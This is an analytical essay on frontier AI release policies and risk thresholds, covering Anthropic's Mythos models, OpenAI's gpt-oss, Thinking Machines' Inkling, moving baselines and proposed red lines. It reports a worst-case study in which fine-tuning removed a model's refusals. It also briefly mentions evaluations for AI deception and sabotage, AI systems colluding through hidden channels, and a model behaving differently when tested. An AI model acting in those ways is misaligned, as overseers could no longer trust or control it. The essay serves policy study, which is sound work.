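The policy did not require Anthropic to limit the release of Mythos Preview. According to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card, Anthropic judged that the model had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold. The model could save even experts substantial time. Anthropic responded with filters, access controls and security for the weights, and rated the remaining catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible". The policy prescribes these safeguards for CB-1, so Anthropic could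 have released the model to everyone with them in place.

The commitments to delay did not apply either. According to *Section 2* of the same summary, the model's abilities had grown faster than the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed this to human research, not AI. The model therefore did not count as highly capable. A cyber threshold could not have required the decision either, because version 3.0 had removed cyber operations from the policy. In a separate risk report, Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment very low, though higher than for earlier models, and wrote that it would need to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low.

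Anthropic's decision to withhold the model was therefore a separate judgment. The old policy probably would not have required that decision on cyber grounds either, because it had no cyber threshold. The case shows that Anthropic can be stricter than its rules, but outsiders could not have predicted the decision from the policy or used the policy to enforce it.

In October, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed version 3.0 among Anthropic's failings because it abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company by listing costly decisions it had made, including delaying Mythos and filtering biology requests aggressively. thezvi accepts that these decisions were costly, but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

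### Mythos 5 and the CB-2 threshold

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 states that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it did not cross CB-2, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

A model can help experts a great deal and still be below the CB-2 threshold, because it must be able to replace them. It crosses the threshold only if a well-funded team could use it to do work, from designing a weapon to deploying it, that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. For example, a model that cut a team's work from three years to one would still be below the threshold if the team needed such a specialist to choose a workable design.

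MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the next version, found that Anthropic's case depended mostly on tests in which people worked with the model. The model failed to provide strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. These are reasonable things to test because a leading specialist would contribute them. But the results depend on the participants' skill and judgment, so they are harder to repeat than the results of an automated test.

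The threshold had also changed two weeks before the Mythos 5 finding. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could "significantly help" attackers such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. On 26 May, Anthropic changed the test to whether the model can substitute for scarce experts, saying that the new wording better captured the threat it was concerned about. Under the old wording, significant help to well-resourced attackers might have been enough. But the old threshold covered only weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, whereas the new one also covers weapons with comparable consequences. Mythos 5 might therefore have stayed below the old threshold too, if its help did not extend to the most destructive weapons.

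Judging the model to be above CB-2 would not have blocked the release, because Anthropic commits only to broader ASL-3 protections and advice to policymakers above that threshold. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not show that a model was below the higher weapons threshold, it could not have deployed the model until it had defined and met the ASL-4 safeguards. The new policy requires much less certainty. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it wrote that it held its judgment about novel weapons "with some uncertainty", and it went ahead with the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

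The statement about uplift concerns Mythos 5 with its safeguards off, while people use Fable 5 with biological safeguards on, so the decision to release Fable 5 depends on the risk that remains with those safeguards in place. Protections also differ between models on the same side of the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, and gave it the same ASL-3 protections as the earlier Opus 4.8. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* mentions that relatively few users had adopted Fable 5, though its filters are only one possible reason.

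### Rising risk and a voluntary pause

In its Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". It then released Fable 5.1 with the higher rating. The release may well have been reasonable, but the policy does not specify how many more times Anthropic could raise its estimate and still release a model. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the report but, according to thezvi, did not. METR, an outside testing organisation, later questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

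Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that in November Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and introduced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve later ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, and that no safety incident had prompted the training delay.

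These steps resemble the old pause rule because a missing safeguard delays both training and release. The difference is that Anthropic chose the conditions itself when it announced them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead and partly because of AI's benefits. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. That is a much higher bar than in version 2.2, where a single model without adequate safeguards was enough to require a pause.

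## Two open-weight releases judged by added risk: gpt-oss and Inkling

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra because it judged that safeguards on its own servers had reduced the risk enough. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't rely on such safeguards. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, and Mira Murati's company Thinking Machines published Inkling in July 2026. Each company argued that its model added little to the risk from open models people could already download. OpenAI also tested gpt-oss against a limit that did not depend on other open models, but Thinking Machines has not published such a limit.

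### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

gpt-oss is a pair of text-only models, and the larger one can run on a single high-end graphics processor. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model as released did not reach the High level in any area of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI then asked whether an attacker could retrain it to reach High in biology or cybersecurity. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

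To answer these questions, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, retrained the model as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but lacked the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests cut its refusals to nearly zero and left its general abilities intact. The team then gave one version more training in biology and another more training on cybersecurity puzzles. They did not retrain the model for AI self-improvement because it was not close to the High level in that area.

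OpenAI compared the biology version with human scientists on five tests.

| Test | Human score | Retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers about biological threats | About 20% (experts) | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (strong expert), 80% (experts' consensus) | Between the two |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% (median expert), 54% (experts' consensus) | Below both |
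| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% (strong expert) | Below |

The model was good at answering questions but worse than scientists at working out why experiments failed. OpenAI's finding that it was below the High threshold therefore depended heavily on the two tests of laboratory protocols. o3, a closed OpenAI model near that threshold, had a similar profile. METR (2025) noted that o3 beat the experts on three of four biology tests and fell short only on published protocols.

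The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on hands-on knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. It did about as well as o3 on average across four further tests run with SecureBio. In cybersecurity, it scored three points below o3 on professional-level puzzles, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either area. It probably fell only slightly short in biology, since OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT Agent as High.

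The study may also have underestimated what attackers could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their software tools fairly simple. METR adds that it was not asked to consider better-resourced actors, such as a biology company that retrained the model extensively for its own work and then published the result.

### The comparison with other open models

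OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, another open-weight model. The retrained gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher on SecureBio's tests. During the assessment, other developers released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. It found them competitive with the retrained gpt-oss and concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

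The moving baseline thus helped OpenAI's case before the assessment was finished. A gap of 3 to 5 points is not large, so OpenAI might have reached the same conclusion from the comparison with DeepSeek alone, but it relied on the newer models to explain its decision.

OpenAI retrained gpt-oss for harmful uses but did not retrain the other open models, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. This would make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. However, some of the confidence intervals were several percentage points wide, which makes it hard to tell a small advance from none.

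### What the outside reviewers changed

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed OpenAI's method before the release. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. In response, OpenAI trained the model further to find errors in protocols and added the test based on unpublished protocols. These changes made the finding that the model was below High more reliable, because they concerned the ability that kept it below that level.

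The reviewers had less influence on the decision itself. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR also asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI first described its judgment as "a holistic process" and later mentioned "internal pre-registered thresholds", but did not share the thresholds or the reasons for them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how close the model came to failing. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, though it says the approval process did not change its conclusions.

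### Whether a High result would have blocked the release

A High result in biology would probably have been enough to stop OpenAI from publishing the weights. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk from a model rated High, and OpenAI had shown that retraining could remove the model's refusals.

OpenAI also filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of the training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. This safeguard was harder to undo, because users can't restore missing knowledge just by training a model to stop refusing. But Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model with similar general abilities that OpenAI had trained without the same reduction. OpenAI therefore had no safeguard that had clearly lowered the model's biological abilities and would still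 work after release, so the conditional veto would have ruled out open weights altogether.

The paper's conclusion supports this reading. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach High if progress continues. They think developers will then probably need new methods to keep releasing these models safely, such as a way to prevent users from training a model for certain tasks.

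OpenAI might still have approved the release. The Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose, so it could have asked for less protection if an equally dangerous open model had already been available. The framework's competitor clause would have been harder to use, because it requires OpenAI to remain more protective than its rival, and users could strip the refusals from both models.

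Benefits would not have offset a High result. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss nearly matched o3 on a test of health conversations, and suggested that open models could be especially useful in global health, where cost and privacy matter. But it did not offer these benefits as a reason to accept a High result.

### Inkling and the most open option

Inkling is a much larger model that accepts text, images and audio. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives its release date as 15 July. The company explained its decision on 31 July, the day after it released a smaller version, Inkling-Small. According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), it tested the models in three ways:

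- **Internal tests** covered knowledge and practical ability in dangerous fields, general misuse, and harmful prompts in 17 languages. The results were in line with those of other open-weight models.
- **Four outside organisations** tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tested weapons-related and cyber abilities, and Apollo Research looked for signs that the model might deceive people or sabotage their work.
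- **A fine-tuning study** estimated what the models could do in the worst case, after someone had retrained them.

Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. This is plausible, because stronger open models were already available. GLM 5.2 scored 40.1% on a set of very hard academic questions, where Inkling scored 29.7%, and 82.7% on a test of computer tasks, where Inkling scored 63.8%. But these tests measure general ability, and the model card gives no scores for the biological or cyber tests. The card does include a test on which Inkling resisted harmful prompts better than the five other open models, but this matters less for an open-weight model because users can remove the refusals.

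Thinking Machines also wrote that finding no advance in dangerous abilities is "important but not sufficient". Two models may have the same knowledge, yet one may be easier to use for harm, so the company considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, its accessibility, or the ease of customising it could make a harmful ability easier to use. For example, a novice could photograph a failed experiment and ask what went wrong, so a model that accepts images might help more than a text-only model that did equally well on written questions. OpenAI had similarly noted that gpt-oss was less useful in a laboratory because it could not process images.

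Existing open models provide more of a baseline for images than for audio. In the model card, Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.6 both scored higher than Inkling on a test of visual reasoning. For audio, the card compares Inkling only with a closed model. Hardware requirements partly favour releasing Inkling, since even the compressed version needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 80 for the larger gpt-oss model. But outside companies also offer Inkling over the internet, so users don't need that hardware.

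The company's general rule is to choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. A developer might start by giving a few vetted users access to a hosted model, then open it to the public with monitoring, and finally publish the weights. It could also let users retrain the model on the developer's servers, where the developer can still revoke access. Each release provides evidence for the next decision, and a developer may later publish a model it once held back if society's defences have improved.

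In the invented example, this rule would lead to releasing the hosted version, because only that version stays within the biological limit. The rule therefore works like a conditional veto on each form of release, combined with a preference for openness among the forms that pass. The benefits of openness explain that preference, but they do not justify releasing a form that fails.

This reading requires a limit, and Thinking Machines has not set one. It says its approach is not yet "a complete release standard" and that it still has to work out what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, how to treat uncertainty, and what should make it stop. Without these answers, two careful developers could follow the same rule and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

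Inkling also seems to have skipped the middle stages. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the full weights were available when the model went live on Tinker, the company's retraining service. The outside testers had early access, but the company appears not to have offered a period of monitored public use before letting anyone download the model. The rule allows this if the earlier evidence is strong enough, but the company gave up the chance to learn from ordinary users while it could still withdraw the model.

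### What a marginal test does to a veto

A developer that applies a veto to marginal risk counts only the risk its release adds. A dangerous ability then does not block the release if people can already get the same help elsewhere.

In the invented example, publishing the weights raises the yearly chance of an attack from 10 in 100,000 to 14 in 100,000. If a rival publishes an equally capable model first, the chance is already 14 in 100,000, and the developer's model adds almost nothing. The model then passes the limit it would have failed before the rival's release, though its capabilities haven't changed.

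Whether this is a loophole depends on the purpose of the veto. If the purpose is to prevent attacks, refusing the second model achieves very little, and patients lose any medical benefit it would have added. But if the purpose is to keep total risk below some level, the marginal test is not enough, because it doesn't measure the total. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) also used marginal risk in its 2024 report on open weights, so the problem extends beyond companies.

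The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, contrasts fixed and moving baselines. A fixed baseline is clear and consistent, but it may disadvantage a careful developer if others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and it ignores changes in the threat unrelated to AI. A moving baseline reflects changes in the world, but one irresponsible release can lower the standard for everyone.

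Several companies use a moving baseline, at least in part. According to the Forum, Microsoft compares a model with currently available tools, including open-weight models, while Amazon looks for a "material" gain over public research and existing tools. Google may adjust its security requirements if a model is not meaningfully more capable than widely available ones, provided those models have not demonstrably contributed to severe harm. Google's condition is sensible, but it offers little protection against rare catastrophes, because a dangerous model may be available for years before anyone uses it in an attack.

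OpenAI judged gpt-oss against both a fixed baseline and a moving one. The High level in biology is fixed because it compares a model with the tools of 2021, while the comparison with other open models used whatever was available at the time. A model that reached High would therefore have failed the first test even if Kimi K2 had been equally dangerous. Thinking Machines relied mainly on the moving comparison in deciding to release Inkling.

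The baseline rose considerably between the two releases. On a test of fixing real software problems, gpt-oss scored 62.4% and Inkling, released eleven months later, scored 77.6%. On graduate-level science questions, gpt-oss scored 80.1% and Inkling scored 87.2%. The companies ran these tests separately, and neither test measures the ability to cause harm. But Inkling was clearly the more capable model, and Thinking Machines could still conclude that it added no material risk because other open models had also improved. If the baseline had been fixed at August 2025, the company might have found a material increase in risk.

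### Risk creep

The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "risk creep" for the gradual growth of total risk through releases that each add only a little. Suppose ten developers each publish a model that adds 0.9 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack, measured against the world just before its release. If each developer's limit on added risk is 1 in 100,000, all ten models pass, but together they raise the chance by 9 in 100,000, for example from 10 to 19 in 100,000.

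More generally, let $R_0$ be the yearly chance of an attack at the start and $R_n$ the chance after $n$ releases. With a moving baseline and a limit $t$, the $n$th developer needs only

$$R_n - R_{n-1} \le t.$$

Adding up these conditions for all the releases gives

$$R_n - R_0 \le n\,t.$$

The permitted increase therefore grows with the number of releases. With a fixed baseline, the condition is $R_n - R_0 \le t$ regardless of the number of models. In the example, the first model would then pass and the second would fail, because the two together add 1.8 in 100,000.

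The arithmetic assumes that every model gives attackers something new. If all ten were equally capable and attackers needed only one, the first would add 0.9 and the other nine almost nothing. Risk creep therefore requires each model to be slightly more useful to attackers than the last, or to reach people the earlier ones did not. Open models keep improving, so the first condition is realistic.

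Small steps are also hard to detect. A developer whose model scores three points above the best existing open model may reasonably call the difference insignificant, given the noise in the tests. After ten such releases, the best open model would score 30 points higher than at the start. Wallace and colleagues warn about this possibility in their study of gpt-oss, and argue that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk so that a series of releases doesn't bring open models to the High or Critical level.

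Risk grows faster if developers limit the ratio of each increase instead of the amount. Suppose each developer allows its model to make an attack up to 1.1 times as likely, and each of the ten models makes it 1.09 times as likely. All of them pass, but the yearly chance rises from 10 to about 23.7 in 100,000, because each increase builds on the previous ones. A developer that judges its model against the current best model is closer to using a ratio, so it should not assume that equal-looking steps add equal amounts of risk.

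An open release can also help other developers build later models. Axios reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of Inkling's training. If an open model makes its successors cheaper to build or better, part of their risk comes from the original release. Comparing test scores on the day of release does not account for that risk.

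Defenders of the marginal test can reply that refusing the tenth model would prevent little if nobody can recall the first nine. The yearly chance of an attack would be 18.1 in 100,000 instead of 19, a reduction of about 5%. If an attack would kill a million people, the refusal would prevent nine expected deaths a year. Apart from the biological risk, a model as beneficial as the one in the invented example would save a net 700 lives a year, so refusing it would lead to far more deaths than it prevented.

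This is a good argument about the tenth release, but every developer after the first could have made it too. Even the second could have said that refusing would leave the risk from the first release in place. If all of them accept the argument, the total reaches 9 in 100,000. The tenth release also raises the baseline for the eleventh. The argument shows that one developer's late refusal achieves little, but not that the world should accept all ten releases.

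A fixed baseline has the opposite weakness. Suppose nine models have already added 8.1 in 100,000 to the risk, and a tenth developer has a model no more capable than the ninth. Releasing it would add almost no risk, but the total would exceed a limit of 1 in 100,000 measured from the original baseline. The developer would have to withhold the model, giving up its benefits without making anyone much safer.

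Using both tests would limit the total without making it depend on one small threshold. For example, developers could require each release to add no more than 1 in 100,000 and all releases together to add no more than 5 in 100,000. If each model added 0.9, the first five would pass, bringing the total to 4.5, and the sixth would fail because it would raise the total to 5.4. But the sixth developer would have to withhold a model no worse than the ones its rivals had published, only because it came later. That developer would have a reason to publish early, perhaps before finishing its tests, and a company that ignored the shared limit could use up the rest of it.

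The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to safety standards as strict as the current industry baseline, and share enough information for others to know that baseline. This would stop a developer from falling behind its peers on safety, but risk creep could continue because developers with equally strict safeguards could still release one increasingly capable model after another. For open weights, the shared standard would also have to cover what a model can do after users remove its safeguards.

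## Researchers' proposals: risk thresholds, intolerable risks and international red lines

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote the limits for their own models, and Thinking Machines released Inkling without publishing any. Several groups of researchers have proposed limits that outsiders could set or check. The groups disagree about what a limit should measure and whether large benefits could ever justify releasing a model that exceeds it.

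### Limiting risk instead of ability

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that a company should set risk thresholds, which define how much risk it will accept, before it decides which abilities are too dangerous. The invented developer's limit of 1 in 100,000 per year on added biological risk is one such threshold.

Researchers who propose risk thresholds prefer them in principle to limits on ability, because ability is only a rough guide to harm. A developer that asks only whether an ability could lead to a catastrophe may refuse to release a model that would do little damage in practice, for example because society has strong defences. Risk thresholds also let a company measure biological and cyber harm in the same unit and direct its safety work to the larger risk. If the company sets the limit in advance, it will also be harder to conclude,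 once the model is finished, that the risk was acceptable all along.

A company can use a risk threshold directly by estimating a model's risk, comparing the estimate with the threshold, and adding safeguards until the model passes. Under American aviation guidance, for example, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. A company can also use a risk threshold indirectly, by working out in advance which level of ability would push the risk over the limit. It then tests its models against that level, which serves as a capability threshold.

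In the invented example, the limit allows an uplift of 1.1. With direct use, the developer would estimate the uplift of every new model. With indirect use, it would work out once what test scores a model with an uplift of 1.1 would get and then compare each new model's scores with those.

Koessler and colleagues recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds for now, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant information is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence about who might attack. Until estimates improve, the researchers would treat a risk threshold as one consideration among several, both in setting capability thresholds and in deciding whether to release a model. Exceeding the risk threshold might require the company to inform its board or a regulator,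 or to run more tests, without automatically blocking the release.

The indirect route still depends on the estimate they distrust. Someone has to decide which test scores correspond to an uplift of 1.1, and the laboratory trial with 153 novices left a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The company does gain time, because it can make the estimate once, with outside help, instead of in the weeks before a launch. But treating the threshold as one consideration among several weakens an argument for having it, because a company that can set a breach aside can again persuade itself that the risk is acceptable.

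Risk thresholds can also limit the total risk from several dangers. Koessler and colleagues describe how the American aerospace industry once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers during a rocket launch: debris, toxic release and blast. It later switched to a combined limit of 100 in a million. A launch with a risk of 50 in a million from debris and 10 in a million from each of the others would have failed the old rule, but it passes the new one with a total of 70. The combined limit is simpler, but it lets a low risk from blast make up for a high risk from debris, which separate vetoes would not allow.

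### How benefits can raise the limit

Safety regulators often advise people to ignore benefits when a risk is above the unacceptable level. Koessler and colleagues think this advice applies only when someone is using a limit that has already been set. In their view, whoever sets the limit should always consider benefits, and greater benefits justify a less strict limit. The limit would then be set by net balancing, and a developer would apply it as a veto.

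The proposal also lets companies consider benefits later. If a company's risk estimates suggest that a capability threshold is too lax, it might still keep the threshold because the capability is very useful. This brings the proposal closer to net balancing than the word "threshold" suggests.

Suppose a regulator set the biological limit by balancing, and treated the invented model as typical. Apart from the biological risk, the model saves a net 700 lives a year. If an attack would kill a million people, those benefits would outweigh an added risk of up to 70 in 100,000, which is 70 times the invented developer's limit. If an attack would kill 100 million, the limit would be only 0.7 in 100,000. The open-weight model's risk of 4 in 100,000 is within the first limit but exceeds the second. A developer applying a veto doesn't have to estimate how many people an attack would kill, but a regulator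 that sets the limit this way does.

A regulator can set a looser limit where reducing the risk is expensive, or it can keep the upper limit fixed and consider costs only below it, as under ALARP. The first option would be a poor one for open weights. The only safeguard sure to work may be to keep the weights private, which would mean giving up all the benefits of openness. Because that loss counts as a cost of the safeguard, the regulator could end up with its loosest limit where safeguards are weakest.

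Regulators in other industries have mostly copied their risk limits from one another, but the limits still differ. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a British authority treated a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, while a Swiss authority set the limit at 1 in a billion for fixed installations and tunnels. The Dutch nuclear limit falls with the square of the death toll, from 1 in 100,000 per year for 10 deaths to 1 in a billion for 1,000. Extended to a million deaths, it would be 1 in a quadrillion, far below what an AI developer could demonstrate.

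The maritime industry is one of the few that uses cost-benefit analysis systematically. Its regulators calculated how much benefit aviation, which has a good safety record, produces for each life lost, and applied the same ratio to shipping. They used company revenue as the measure of benefit. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would miss many of AI's benefits, such as scientific advances. The problem is severe for open-weight models because developers give them away. If the ratio were £1 billion per death, a model expected to add 40 deaths a year would have to earn £40 billion a year, so a free model would fail the test even if it saved a thousand lives.

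Google openly stated a balancing rule in its 2018 principles, promising to proceed despite a material risk of harm only where it believed "the benefits substantially outweigh the risks". Koessler and colleagues quote this rule and call it a very vague risk threshold, because its effect depends entirely on how Google would apply it. They consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set limits, since companies profit from a release while others bear much of the risk.

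### Limits that no benefit can move

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), writing for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, take a stricter view of the worst risks in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They call intolerable risks "absolute" and say no benefit could justify failing to make every reasonable effort to avoid them. They want regulators to explain how to weigh harms against benefits for risks that only approach this level. This hybrid rule also covers far more than the companies' frameworks do, because its eight categories of risk include discrimination and socioeconomic disruption as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

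The researchers set a limit by starting from an outcome that nobody should accept and placing the threshold well short of it. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the threshold when it is "substantially more useful" to an attacker than sources such as scientific literature and technical manuals. They recommend running an inexpensive benchmark first and having specialists test the model intensively if it scores high.

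They accept that a novice's access to weapons knowledge might be tolerable if the novice had almost no chance of obtaining the materials. But because nobody can estimate that chance reliably, they don't loosen the threshold on that basis.

Raman and colleagues are strictest about open-weight models. They suggest a limit halfway to the level of a human expert, since users can retrain the model and the developer cannot withdraw it. They also want some thresholds to apply regardless of safeguards, which would turn a conditional veto into an outright one. They reject the argument that a new open model is acceptable because it adds little to earlier ones, calling it a "slippery slope". Thinking Machines relied mainly on that argument when it released Inkling.

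A halfway limit might well have stopped the release of gpt-oss, because the retrained model beat at least one human score on three of OpenAI's five biology tests. Raman and colleagues do not say on how many tests a model would have to exceed the limit, so OpenAI could have disputed the result, but with much less room to do so.

Their advice on uncertainty is harder to follow, because it can require a trial too large for any developer to run before every release. A developer may compare either its average estimate or the upper end of its confidence interval with the limit. They say that if the interval includes the limit, the developer should collect more data. The range from the novice trial includes 1.1, so the invented developer would need a larger trial. In the real trial, 6.6% of participants without AI completed the three core tasks. A trial would need about 23,000 people in each group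 to distinguish that rate from one 1.1 times as high, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Raman and colleagues base their vetoes on the argument that no benefit could justify an intolerable risk, but they set their thresholds below that level to leave a margin of safety. A model can therefore cross a threshold while its actual risk is still tolerable, and the argument does not show that such a model's benefits are irrelevant. They could reasonably reply that a margin is useless if companies can argue it away one model at a time, but this reply rests on distrust of case-by-case judgment rather than on the claim that no benefit could make up for the harm. They also concede that some crossings should lead only to stronger risk management, not to a halt in development or deployment.

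The word "substantial" causes a more practical difficulty. Raman and colleagues define it only as more than detectable, and give a 10% gain in accuracy as an example of a detectable but not significant effect. They want thresholds specific enough for independent evaluators to reach the same verdict, but two careful evaluators could easily disagree about whether a 30% gain is substantial.

### Red lines between governments

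The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, asks governments to agree on enforceable boundaries for AI. The Future Society, one of the organisations behind it, followed up that December at the Athens Roundtable, which met in London. In a closed session, 76 experts from 16 countries, including people from AI companies and government safety institutes, discussed possible boundaries. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* sets out the ideas that gained notable support in seven areas, though participants did not reach full consensus on them. The table shows some of these ideas.

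| Subject | What the red line would prohibit | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Releasing a system that can shift beliefs or create emotional attachments on a scale that threatens many users' autonomy | Release |
| Child sexual abuse material | Publicly deploying an advanced system that is able to generate it | Release |
| Self-harm | Guiding or encouraging users to harm themselves or others | Behaviour |
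| Collusion | Using hidden channels to coordinate with other AI systems or unauthorised people | Behaviour |
| Self-improvement | Letting a system update its own weights in real time | Development |
| Resources | Giving advanced models access to the hardware they run on, or to large financial or cloud services | Use |

Only the first two would act as vetoes on release. A ban on a behaviour lets the developer release a model and applies only once the model shows that behaviour. That may be enough for a hosted model, which the developer can correct or withdraw, but nobody can recall copies of open weights after a breach. The rule on abuse material, by contrast, could forbid open weights for many capable image generators if "able to generate" includes what a model can do after retraining.

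A red line also has to specify whether it applies to a model before or after safeguards are added. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a list of red lines that Western and Chinese scientists agreed on in March 2024. One is that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. By September 2026, OpenAI had given GPT-6 Astra its Critical rating for cybersecurity, which describes a very similar ability, and had released the model. If the red line applies to the model before safeguards, the release crossed it. If it applies to the model with safeguards, it is a conditional veto much like OpenAI's own, and the dispute is again about whether the safeguards were good enough.

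The participants in London saw many obstacles themselves. Companies already use AI to improve AI, so any limit on self-improvement would look arbitrary. A model that behaves differently when tested could hide a breach. Governments might claim exemptions for national security, and a universal limit on loss of control would need the United States and China to agree, which participants thought would be difficult at present. The proposal depends most on this agreement, because a country that stopped alone would give up the benefits without removing the risk from its rival's models.

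Participants also discussed benefits. Some wanted strict bans to protect children from manipulative systems. Others warned that broad restrictions could infringe children's freedom of expression and leave them less able to cope with a world full of AI. Several objected to the industry's demand for "quantifiable evidence" before anyone acts, because psychological harm builds up slowly and might never be proven. Net balancing has the same weakness if a developer leaves out every harm it can't yet measure.

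As a nearer-term step, The Future Society recommends that regulators hold companies to the limits in their own frameworks, and gives Anthropic's and OpenAI's as examples. But companies can change these limits. In February 2026 Anthropic removed most of its pause rule, and in April Meta replaced "stop development" with "develop with mitigations". Unless the law also restricted such changes, a regulator would have to enforce whichever version a company had published last.

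### Openness in tiers

Özcan and colleagues apply limits to the form of release rather than to the whole model, and propose that developers make a model only as open as they can show to be safe. Most models could still be open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific benefits, the developer could let verified researchers download it, as medical databases such as UK Biobank do with sensitive data. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that gives them no access to the weights. The most capable models might have no safe open tier.

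In this scheme, benefits can justify giving a dangerous model to a restricted group, but they can't move it into the fully open tier. Thinking Machines has a similar rule for choosing between forms of release. Özcan and colleagues go further and ask for common standards, so that a developer would not be the only judge of its own evidence.

Their main reason is that companies reach inconsistent decisions. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons. DeepSeek's open-weight R1, which had minimal restrictions on its use, then scored higher on combined benchmarks. These benchmarks measured general ability, so they do not prove that R1 was equally dangerous, but there was no shared test that could have shown whether it was.

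Verified downloads are the weakest part of the scheme. Suppose 300 laboratories receive the weights of the pathogen-capable model, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of leaking them or having them stolen. The chance of at least one leak or theft is about 26% in the first year and 78% over five years. A single leak would turn the restricted release into an open one. Biobanks face leaks too, but stolen medical records do not help anyone build a weapon. Özcan and colleagues themselves mention reports that Chinese researchers used Meta's open models for military purposes although the licence forbade it. Sandboxes avoid this danger because the weights stay with the developer.

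The tiers also need thresholds that do not yet exist. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop them with specialists in fields such as biology, but the specialists may disagree. Their paper compares two reports on biological misuse. The American National Academies focused on specialised design tools, and RAND focused on general language models. Both concluded that AI could not yet create a biological threat without expert help, but RAND saw much more urgency. An institute that followed RAND would probably close the open tier sooner.

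### What experts supported in a survey

Schuett and colleagues asked experts about several of these ideas in September and October 2024. They invited 379 people, mostly from an expert network run by the intergovernmental OECD, and 166 took part. Participants came in similar proportions from academia, government, business and civil society. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The survey defined a red line as an unacceptable ability "regardless of mitigation measures", which makes it an unconditional veto.

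| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Some thresholds should be red lines | 1.01 |
| Some thresholds should be risk thresholds | 1.07 |
| Some thresholds should combine abilities and safeguards | 1.13 |
| If a model crosses a red line, the company should pause development and deployment | 1.27 |
| If a model exceeds a capability threshold and the company cannot add adequate safeguards, it should pause | 0.83 |
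| If a model exceeds a risk threshold, the company should examine it further before deployment | 1.49 |
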